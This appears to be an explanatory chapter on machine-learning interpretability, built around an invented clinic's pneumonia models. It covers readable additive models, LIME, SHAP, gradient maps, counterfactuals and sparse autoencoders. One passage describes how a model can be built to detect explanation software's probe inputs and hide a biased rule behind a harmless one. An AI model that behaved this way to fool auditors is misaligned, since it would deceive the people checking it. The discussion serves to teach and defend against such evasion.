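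Suppose that the invented clinic also wants to predict which of its pneumonia patients will become seriously ill, and that someone has fitted this score to past records:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 1.5\,(\text{fever}) + 1.0\,(\text{low oxygen}) - 0.8\,(\text{asthma})$$

Each fact counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A patient with fever and low oxygen has log-odds of 0.5, which is a risk of 62%. If the same patient also has asthma, the log-odds fall to −0.3 and the risk to 43%. If the clinic admits patients whose risk is 50% or more, it sends this patient home because of the asthma.

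A doctor does not need any statistics to question why a model treats a lung disease as making pneumonia less dangerous. The doctor can do this before the clinic has scored any patients, and can see exactly which number to change.

### The asthma finding

The asthma term in the invented score is based on a real one. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

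The team also tried a program that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read what it learned. One rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team asked the doctors about this rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma paid attention to their breathing and sought help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

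So the rule described the data correctly but was dangerous for the team's purpose. Hospitals relying on a model that had learned it might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive. Caruana points out that an insurer could properly use the same pattern to estimate its costs.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks, trained on the same records, had learned the pattern too, but nobody could look inside them to check. They could have removed it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried more about patterns that the rule learner had not happened to find. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might also classify them as safe to send home. The team gave up the networks and used logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single weight that they could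 change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. Their additive model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly higher than boosted trees (0.849) and random forests (0.846), two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. Logistic regression scored 0.843. The comparison omits the old neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so they would have scored about the same as the additive model.

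The asthma term appeared again, below zero. Terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s, were also below zero. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it above zero. In the invented score, a weight of zero would return the patient to 62%. Choosing the right value requires medical judgement, because hospitals had treated most asthma patients aggressively and the records cannot show how many would have died without that treatment. Deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem, according to Caruana. When one fact is removed from an additive model, the curves for related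 facts change, so a term such as wheezing could take over part of the pattern.

### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that models used in high-stakes decisions should be readable in the first place, and not only because explanations can be unfaithful. People who make such decisions often know things that the model does not take into account. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, but with a readable model they could see what was missing.

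Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

These advantages would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms applied to the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them, and its best models were short.

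Rudin's comparison with COMPAS is less useful on this point. The three-rule list predicts rearrest in Broward County about as well as COMPAS does, but as she notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a court can replace an expensive secret product with three rules, but it isn't evidence that three rules can match a neural network.

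More recent work mostly supports Rudin on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on such data and that additive models remain competitive, especially on small datasets. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), explainable boosting machines, a modern form of additive model, did well among readable models, and the paper's own partly readable network performed about as well as its opaque counterpart. The readable network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three.

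The largest recent benchmark does not settle the dispute, because it compared readable methods with one another and not with opaque models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas were consistently best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably ahead at sorting cases into two classes, as a diagnosis does, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help to predict which method would do best. Billa and colleagues also warn that researchers who compare methods while introducing their own may unintentionally favour it, a concern that applies to both readable networks above. A buyer therefore has to try several methods on the data in question.

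Rudin proposes a rule that would force sellers to do this. Under it, nobody could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performed equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A clinic can ask for that figure without waiting for a law. For tabular data, sellers seem to have little good reason to refuse, except perhaps that a good readable model takes more expertise and often more computing time to build.

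The argument is much weaker for images and language. A term for age means the same thing for every patient, but a term for one pixel means almost nothing, because the same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that a readable model is harder to define there. She maintains that designers can still build in some readability without losing accuracy, for instance by using networks that compare an image with stored examples. Researchers have since tested this design with sonographers.

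The pneumonia model used X-rays only indirectly, because its 46 facts included findings, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe, that had already been read from the image. A concept bottleneck model automates the reading. A network first estimates how strongly each named finding is present, and a simple weighted sum then turns these estimates into a diagnosis. A doctor can check the sum and dispute a finding, but cannot follow how the network got from the pixels to the finding. The scanner mark could cause errors in that first step, just as it did in the whole network.

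The hypothetical clinic can reasonably insist on a readable score for deciding whom to admit, but it may not find a vendor whose readable model interprets X-rays as accurately as an unreadable one.

### Language models with a readable last step

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs published an attempt to build readability into a language model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights that learned by filling in words hidden from a text. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine", and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

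The model processes a text through the usual opaque layers, and then through an additional layer of concepts. Its score for each possible output token $y$ is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not account for. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. The user can also hide an input word and measure how the score changes. Hiding a word may give an ordinary model an input unlike anything in its training, but Steerling-8B was trained throughout on text with hidden words. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that it represents in a similar way, although similarity does not show that those texts caused the output.

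Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer slightly reduces performance, and that this reduction did not grow when they increased the computing power used for training a thousandfold. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with two to sixteen times as much computing power. These results come from the developer's tests of its own product. They weaken the claim that any readable structure must ruin a language model, but they don't show how much performance a much larger model would lose.

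Only the last step resembles the additive models above. The layers that decide how active each concept is are as opaque as those of any other language model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The labels can also mislead. A concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, and a person would then draw the wrong conclusion from a correct sum. But users can see the unexplained remainder $\rho(y)$, so they can tell when the concepts account for little of an answer.

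### What a reader can miss

A readable term describes the model accurately but may misdescribe the world. The age curve in the pneumonia study jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might reflect how doctors treat the very old. Either jump could also be an accident of the data, and the graph does not show which explanation is right. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a readable model built from simple thresholds, likewise warns that the model's rules may reflect bias or measurement error, and that nobody should treat them as diagnostic thresholds without expert checks.

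People who read a model notice the mistakes that surprise them. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. If the records had exaggerated a risk that doctors already believed in, the term would have seemed to confirm their belief, and probably nobody would have raised it at the meeting.

Large models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built another additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms, and its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of boosted trees. It has the same readable form as the pneumonia model, which had 56 terms, but the researchers did not try to examine it as a whole. Instead, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients.

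That is a sensible way for a doctor to check one prediction, since often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, but it is a poor way to find an unforeseen failure before use. A doctor going through 56 graphs will come to the one for asthma, but a similar mistake in one of 4,456 graphs may go unseen until the model scores a patient it affects.

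## Explaining a single prediction from an opaque model

Suppose the clinic cannot find a readable model that is accurate enough on X-rays, and buys the opaque tool. For one patient, the tool gives a probability of pneumonia of 0.95. A shadow on the lung or the scanner mark in the corner of the image could have produced this figure. An engineer removes one or both from copies of the image and runs the tool on each copy.

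| | Mark absent | Mark present |
|---|---|---|
| **Shadow absent** | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Shadow present** | 0.30 | 0.95 |

These four outputs are plain facts about the tool. Most post hoc methods for classifiers and risk scores collect outputs like these, or measure how steeply the output changes, and then summarize the results in a form a person can understand. The methods summarize in different ways, so their explanations of the same prediction answer different questions.

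### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) shows which parts of an input raise or lower the output when removed. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to use only a classifier's outputs so that it would work on any classifier.

For an image, the software first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out a random selection of patches, runs the opaque model on the altered image, and repeats this many times. Then it fits a weighted sum $g$ to the results by minimising

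$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the opaque model's output for the altered image $z$, and $z'$ is a list of the patches that remain. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like the original image $x$, so the fit is closest near $x$. Limiting the number of patches keeps the sum short enough to read. The user sees the few patches that count most, with the rest greyed out. For text, the software removes words instead of patches and shows the user a short list of words with a bar for each.

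The clinic's case has only two parts to remove, the shadow and the mark. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum is 0.0875, plus 0.225 if the shadow is present, plus 0.625 if the mark is present. It gives 0.9375 for the original image, close to the true 0.95. If copies with one part removed count half as much as the original, and the copy with both removed counts a quarter as much, the weights for the shadow and the mark rise to 0.233 and 0.633. Nothing in the tool determines how much less a copy should count as more parts are removed, so whoever runs the method has to choose.

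The sum fits well here because the effect of each cue hardly depends on the other. Suppose the tool gave 1 when both cues were present and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of cues were weighted equally, the best sum would give each cue 0.5, and it would predict 0.75 for the original image and an impossible −0.25 for the image with neither cue. Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that some models are so nonlinear, even close to the case in question, that no weighted sum describes them faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result along with the explanation.

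LIME can expose a classifier's reliance on a shortcut even when the classifier scores well on a test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one message relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

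An explanation that lists patches of an image can only describe the effects of those patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the colour covers the whole image. Compression traces and differences between scanners are also often spread across an X-ray.

### Dividing the output with Shapley values

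Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to predictions in a method called SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for a given input and a reference output among the features of that input.

Let $F$ be the set of features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The share of feature $i$ is

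$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to those in $S$. The fraction in front of it weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

With two cues there are only two orders. If the shadow arrives first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, and if it arrives after the mark, it raises it from 0.70 to 0.95. The mark raises the output by 0.60 when it arrives first and by 0.65 when it arrives second. So

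$$\phi_{\text{shadow}} = \frac{0.20 + 0.25}{2} = 0.225, \qquad \phi_{\text{mark}} = \frac{0.60 + 0.65}{2} = 0.625$$

The shares add up to 0.85, the rise from 0.10 to 0.95. The user typically sees a bar chart that starts at 0.10 and climbs by each share to 0.95. A doctor who saw this chart would have good reason to set the tool's answer aside and examine the lungs.

Some methods explain a model's output by dividing it into shares, one for each feature. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only such shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME produces Shapley values when its weights are chosen in a particular way. This gives a practical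 way to estimate them, which matters because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features.

The three conditions do not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so the software has to fill them in, usually with values from a set of reference cases. In the calculation above, every reference image lacked both cues. In the next table, the tool and the patient are the same and the reference images still show no shadow, but the number of reference images that carry the mark varies.

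| Reference images with the mark | Starting output | Shadow's share | Mark's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.2375 | 0.3125 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the mark scores zero because every reference image also has it. The arithmetic is right, since the mark doesn't distinguish this patient from others scanned on the same machine. But a doctor could easily read the zero as evidence that the tool doesn't use the mark. If the developer took the reference images from the hospitals with the marked scanner, the chart would hide the shortcut the doctor most needs to know about.

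When features occur together, the explanation also depends on how we choose to fill in absent ones. Lundberg and Lee define this as estimating absent features from the present ones, but they often treat features as independent to make the calculation practical. Suppose a network outputs 1 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise. Half of the reference images show a shadow, and the mark appears on 95% of those and 5% of the others. For an image with both, the original definition gives the shadow 0.225 of the total of 0.50 because shadows and marks usually occur together, even though the network ignores the shadow. Treating the two as independent correctly gives the shadow nothing, but it requires running the network on many images with a shadow and no mark, which are rare in the data.

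### Heat maps from gradients

A gradient heat map shows which pixels in an image would change the model's output most if altered slightly. The software computes the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, using the procedure that adjusts weights during training, and colours the pixels with steep slopes. This is fast, but it requires access to the network's internals, which the seller may not provide.

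Suppose that each of the clinic's two cues can vary in strength from 0 to 1, with $s$ for the shadow and $m$ for the mark, and that the output is

$$f(s, m) = 0.10 + 0.20\,s + 0.60\,m + 0.05\,sm$$

This matches all four outputs in the first table. For the patient's image, where both cues are at full strength, the slope is 0.25 for the shadow and 0.65 for the mark. In a real network, slopes can be misleading because the output often levels off. Once a network is almost certain of pneumonia, slightly dimming the decisive region may not change the output, so the map will be faint there.

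Integrated Gradients was designed for this problem. The software starts from a baseline image, often entirely black, and moves in small steps towards the patient's image. For pixel $j$, with $x_j$ its value in the patient's image and $b_j$ its value in the baseline $b$, it computes

$$(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope along the way. Starting from an image with neither of the clinic's two cues, this gives the cues 0.225 and 0.625, the same as their Shapley values, though the two methods can differ for more complicated models. The result again depends on the baseline. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input gets zero credit, whatever the network does with it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline gives little credit to the dark area that a collapsed lung leaves.

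Another popular variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps, which makes the result less speckled.

All of these maps show where the network was sensitive but not what it found there. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the network detected the shadow, the edge of a rib or a trace of the scanner. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, collect several known failures. In one study, a constant shift in the input data altered several kinds of heat map even though the network's prediction stayed the same. In a case from Rudin, two entirely different predictions came with nearly identical maps. (Some maps also look much the same for an untrained network, a finding from one of the standard tests of faithfulness.)

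### Counterfactuals and what they let a person contest

People affected by a decision often want to know what would have changed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling them, for example, that the bank refused their loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered them one at £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for an input $x'$ that gets the desired result and differs as little as possible from the real input $x$. It does this by minimising a distance $d(x, x')$ subject to the model's output $f(x')$ reaching the threshold.

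If the clinic's tool reports "pneumonia" at 0.50 or above, removing the mark would change its answer because the output falls to 0.30, but removing the shadow would not because the output stays at 0.70. A doctor can understand this without knowing about shares or slopes. For images, an unrestricted search for the smallest change that flips a network's answer is of little use, because it may find a faint pattern that nobody can see. The search has to be limited to meaningful changes.

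For tables of facts, the smallest change that would alter a prediction isn't always the most useful one to report. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering whether they could really change the facts involved. The counterfactuals are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the last two aims need different counterfactuals. Advice for next time, which they call recourse, has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. The grounds for contesting a decision tend to be things a person cannot change and the decision-maker had no right to use, such as race. For example, in the invented clinic's other problem, deciding whom to admit, one patient had a predicted risk of 43% and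 went home. Without asthma, the patient's predicted risk would have been 62%, and the clinic would have admitted them. The patient cannot use this as advice, but any doctor who hears it has grounds to ask for a review.

Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if the person has information strong enough to trigger such a review. They then consider three ways a decision can be wrong, and counterfactuals help less with each one than with the one before.

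A single true counterfactual can be enough to support a claim of discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, they have a case even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and an organisation that chooses which to disclose can pick harmless ones, such as that one more year of experience would have been enough. The work of checking them all grows quickly, because a model may reject someone only for a combination of characteristics. For example, changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might not have got them an interview, while changing both would have. With ten such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

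A model may also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The link between a vegan diet and fatigue is medically reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But it doesn't apply to this man, because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which the body tends to hold too much iron. Only someone who knows about iron, anaemia and thalassaemia could spot the mistake from the counterfactual.

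Counterfactuals are least useful for finding factual errors in the record. A woman whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts will discover the mistake only if the one counterfactual she receives mentions debt. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose a limited number of changes to their own case and see the results, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and the model. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. This seems an improvement on one counterfactual chosen by the organisation, but counterfactuals originally appealed because they were cheap and anybody could use them, and the proposal gives up much of that. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

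### Training examples as explanations

An explanation can also point to past cases. There are two versions, and they answer different questions.

One method shows the training examples that the network treats as most similar to the case at hand. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the training images whose lists are closest to the patient's. The doctor sees a handful of old X-rays with their labels. If all of them carry the scanner mark, the doctor may notice it, or may notice only that they all show pneumonia. Similarity also does not establish that these images caused the output, and the same limit applied to the training texts retrieved by Steerling-8B.

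The other version looks for influential examples, meaning those that would have changed the output had they been missing from the training set. For training example $i$, the influence on the output for $x$ is

$$f_w(x) - f_{w_{-i}}(x)$$

where $w$ are the trained weights and $w_{-i}$ are the weights after training without that example. Retraining a large network once for each example would be far too expensive, so software normally estimates the difference from gradients. This method addresses a question that the others don't touch, where the model's behaviour came from, and it can uncover a wrongly labelled image.

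The estimates are easily thrown off in large networks, because changing the random starting weights also changes the output, sometimes by more than removing one image does. Influence can also be shared among many images. If the tool learned from 950 marked images to associate the mark with pneumonia, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so none would stand out. The developer would have to suspect the whole group and measure the effect of removing it.

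### Altered inputs and shared evidence

LIME and many forms of SHAP depend on the model's outputs for inputs that do not occur in practice. For example, a chest X-ray with grey patches is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output falls after the explanation software greys out part of the lung, the cause may be the missing shadow or the grey patch itself. Filling the gap with pixels from another patient avoids the grey patch but may create another unrealistic image, such as one in which a rib stops halfway.

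This also makes deception possible. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, cite research showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to make a biased model look fair. For example, a seller could build a model that applies a biased rule to real people but switches to a harmless one when it detects the artificial inputs. A buyer who checked only the explanations would see the harmless rule.

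Explanations can also understate evidence that appears in several places. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Suppose that an image has 20 patches, and that any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0.10 to 0.90. Removing a few patches then has no effect. Shapley values divide the rise of 0.80 equally, giving each patch 0.04, which looks negligible on a chart. The user would see an image with no important region, although the tool had relied entirely on recognising the hospital.

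### Different methods, different answers

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 22 said they almost always applied several to the same prediction. Twenty-one had often found that the methods gave conflicting results, for example about which features mattered most or whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. One participant described a refused loan for which a past bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

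The researchers then measured how often this happens, applying six methods to models trained on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in a text.

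On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001. The agreement between LIME and SHAP is limited evidence that their rankings are right, because both fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs for images with missing patches and could easily make the same mistake.

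Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. If a readable model adds 0.03 to a risk score for each year of age, and the average patient is 60, then the slope for age is 0.03 for a 60-year-old, but the Shapley value is zero because this patient's age is average. The slope describes how the score would change if the patient were slightly older, while the Shapley value compares the patient with the average patient. Part of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured is probably of this kind, since plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad but poorly with methods that multiply slopes by the size of the input.

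Even so, a user who doesn't know this has to choose between charts that seem to answer the same question. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods, in 86% of answers they either gave an arbitrary reason for preferring one, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing the conflict during training by rewarding a model for behaving in ways that different methods explain alike. That may produce a simpler model, but once a developer has trained for agreement, the agreement provides little independent evidence that the explanations are true.

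### The impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot be relied on for some of the questions people use them to answer. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

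Suppose that a user wants to know whether the tool's output responds to small changes in the mark's brightness. The user looks at the mark's share and applies some rule, such as "a large share means that it responds". Let $\text{Sens}$ be the probability that the rule correctly detects a response, and $\text{Spec}$ the probability that it correctly reports no response, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then for every possible rule,

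$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

Ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin would give 0.5 for both, which meets this limit exactly. So no rule based on the shares can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

A case with one feature shows why. Imagine two networks that both give 0.10 for an image without the mark and 0.70 for a patient's image in which the mark has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one network, the output levels off long before 0.8, so a slightly dimmer mark makes no difference. In the other, the output is climbing steeply at 0.8. Completeness requires the mark's share to be 0.60 in both, so nobody can distinguish the networks by their shares. The general proof uses the same idea, because a neural network can behave in almost any way near the patient's image and in another way far from it, and a complete method's shares mix the two behaviors.

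The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to models already known to behave simply. It also concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent, and the models that training produces may not resemble that case. Finally, it concerns small changes near the image, with a baseline further away. For the clinic's patient, the mark's share is the average of a rise of 0.60 and a rise of 0.65, so it describes fairly well what happens when somebody removes the mark completely.

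To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the shares to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance almost everywhere. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. (The image tests treated single pixels as features. A patch the size of the scanner mark might be an easier target.)

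Their alternative is to choose a precise question and run the model many times to answer it. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This calculation requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The clinic's engineer did a small version of this test by painting out the mark. Such testing is the most dependable of these procedures when someone already suspects a particular feature.

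### Robustness as a partial defence

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a second model faithfully reproduced an opaque one in a form people could understand, the original would no longer be opaque. They conclude that either a post hoc explanation is unfaithful or nobody can know whether it is faithful. The argument is persuasive against claims to have explained an entire network, but it is weaker against explanations of single predictions, which can be true about one narrow matter without reproducing the model. For example, the tool's output did fall from 0.95 to 0.30 when the engineer painted out the mark, though the tool remains opaque. Afroogh and colleagues accept that post hoc methods are useful for finding faults in models.

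Schuster and Boge more constructively propose testing whether explanations hold up under variation, as scientists do when they repeat a measurement with different instruments, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare a method's output with. They set two requirements.

Each method must first be robust in itself. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and $X(z)$ is the explanation of case $z$, this means

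$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow d\bigl(X(z_i), X(z_j)\bigr) < \delta$$

$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \Rightarrow d\bigl(X(z_i), X(z_j)\bigr) > \delta'$$

where $d'$ measures the distance between cases, $d$ measures the distance between explanations, and the other symbols are tolerances that the user sets. They also give a looser version of the second condition, since two different cases may sometimes deserve the same explanation. The second condition matters because a method that always highlighted the middle of the image would pass the first one perfectly.

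Different methods with the same purpose must agree when they explain the same case and must explain different cases differently. Their agreement is the strongest evidence when they are prone to different errors. At the clinic, a heat map and an edited image that both pointed to the mark would be better evidence than LIME and SHAP both pointing to it.

Several popular methods fail these tests. Failure matters because an explanation that changes for no good reason is a poor basis for accepting or overruling a diagnosis. Passing is harder to interpret. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee truth, and that nobody has yet established how strongly passing their tests correlates with being correct. The user also has to choose the distances and tolerances, and lenient choices could let a poor method pass.

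For a doctor or an auditor, the sensible order is to settle the question first and then choose the method.

| What the user wants to know | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this input push the output up or down? | LIME | A weighted sum may fit the model badly, and the result depends on the choice of patches and weighting |
| How does each feature contribute to the difference from a reference output? | Shapley values | The shares change with the reference cases |
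| Where would a tiny change alter the output? | Gradient heat map | It can miss the effect of larger changes and does not identify what the network found |
| What would have had to be different for another result? | Counterfactual | Many answers are true at once, and someone has to choose among them |
| Which past cases does the model treat as similar? | Similar training examples | Similar cases need not have caused the output |
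| Which training cases led to this output? | Influential training examples | Estimates are unstable, and an effect shared by many examples is hard to see |
| Does the output depend on this particular feature? | Repeated runs on edited inputs | Someone has to suspect the feature first, and the edits must look natural |

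## Explaining what a language model did

The methods in the last table mostly explain a single number, such as a probability of pneumonia. A language model writes its answer token by token, and each token has its own probability, so Shapley values for one paragraph could require a hundred charts. Researchers therefore often examine the calculations inside the network instead, or read what the model writes about its own reasoning.

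Suppose the invented clinic tries a language model that reads a patient's notes, recommends either admission or treatment at home, and gives its reasons. The notes mention asthma and end with a sentence from the referring doctor, who suspects pneumonia. The clinic wants to know whether the mention of asthma or the doctor's sentence affected the recommendation.

### Probes

For each token of the notes, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines the model's prediction of the next token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these lists. To look for asthma, they would collect several thousand sets of notes, half of which mention it, run the model on all of them and record the list $h$ at one layer. They would then fit

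$$\text{log-odds of asthma} = b + w \cdot h$$

to some of the notes and test it on the rest. This is logistic regression again, with the network's internal numbers in place of facts about the patient.

A probe that is right 98% of the time shows that the layer contains information about asthma, but not that later layers use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks. They caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

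Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing the part of $h$ that lies in the direction $w$ and checking whether the recommendation changes. This test covers only one concept, which somebody had to think of first. A probe by itself does not explain any of the model's behaviour. Running one on every answer takes little computation, so it can warn of a known problem, but it is not much use against an unforeseen one.

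### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also let a program find the concepts. Single units are a poor place to look, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, as a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

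$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training chooses the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most entries of $f$ end up at zero. (In practice, researchers also limit the size of the columns of $W_d$, since the program could otherwise shrink every $f_i$ and enlarge the columns to compensate.)

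Suppose that for one token, 50 features of strength 1 leave a squared error of 4, while 20 such features leave an error of 10. The total for each description is its error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of its feature strengths. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 9 and 12, so the 50-feature description has the lower total. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 29 and 20, so the 20-feature description does. The number of concepts in the explanation therefore depends partly on a setting that a researcher chose.

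An autoencoder does not label the features it finds in a language model, so researchers look up the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label, or have another language model write it. They can then raise or lower the feature's activation and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they set its activation very high, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

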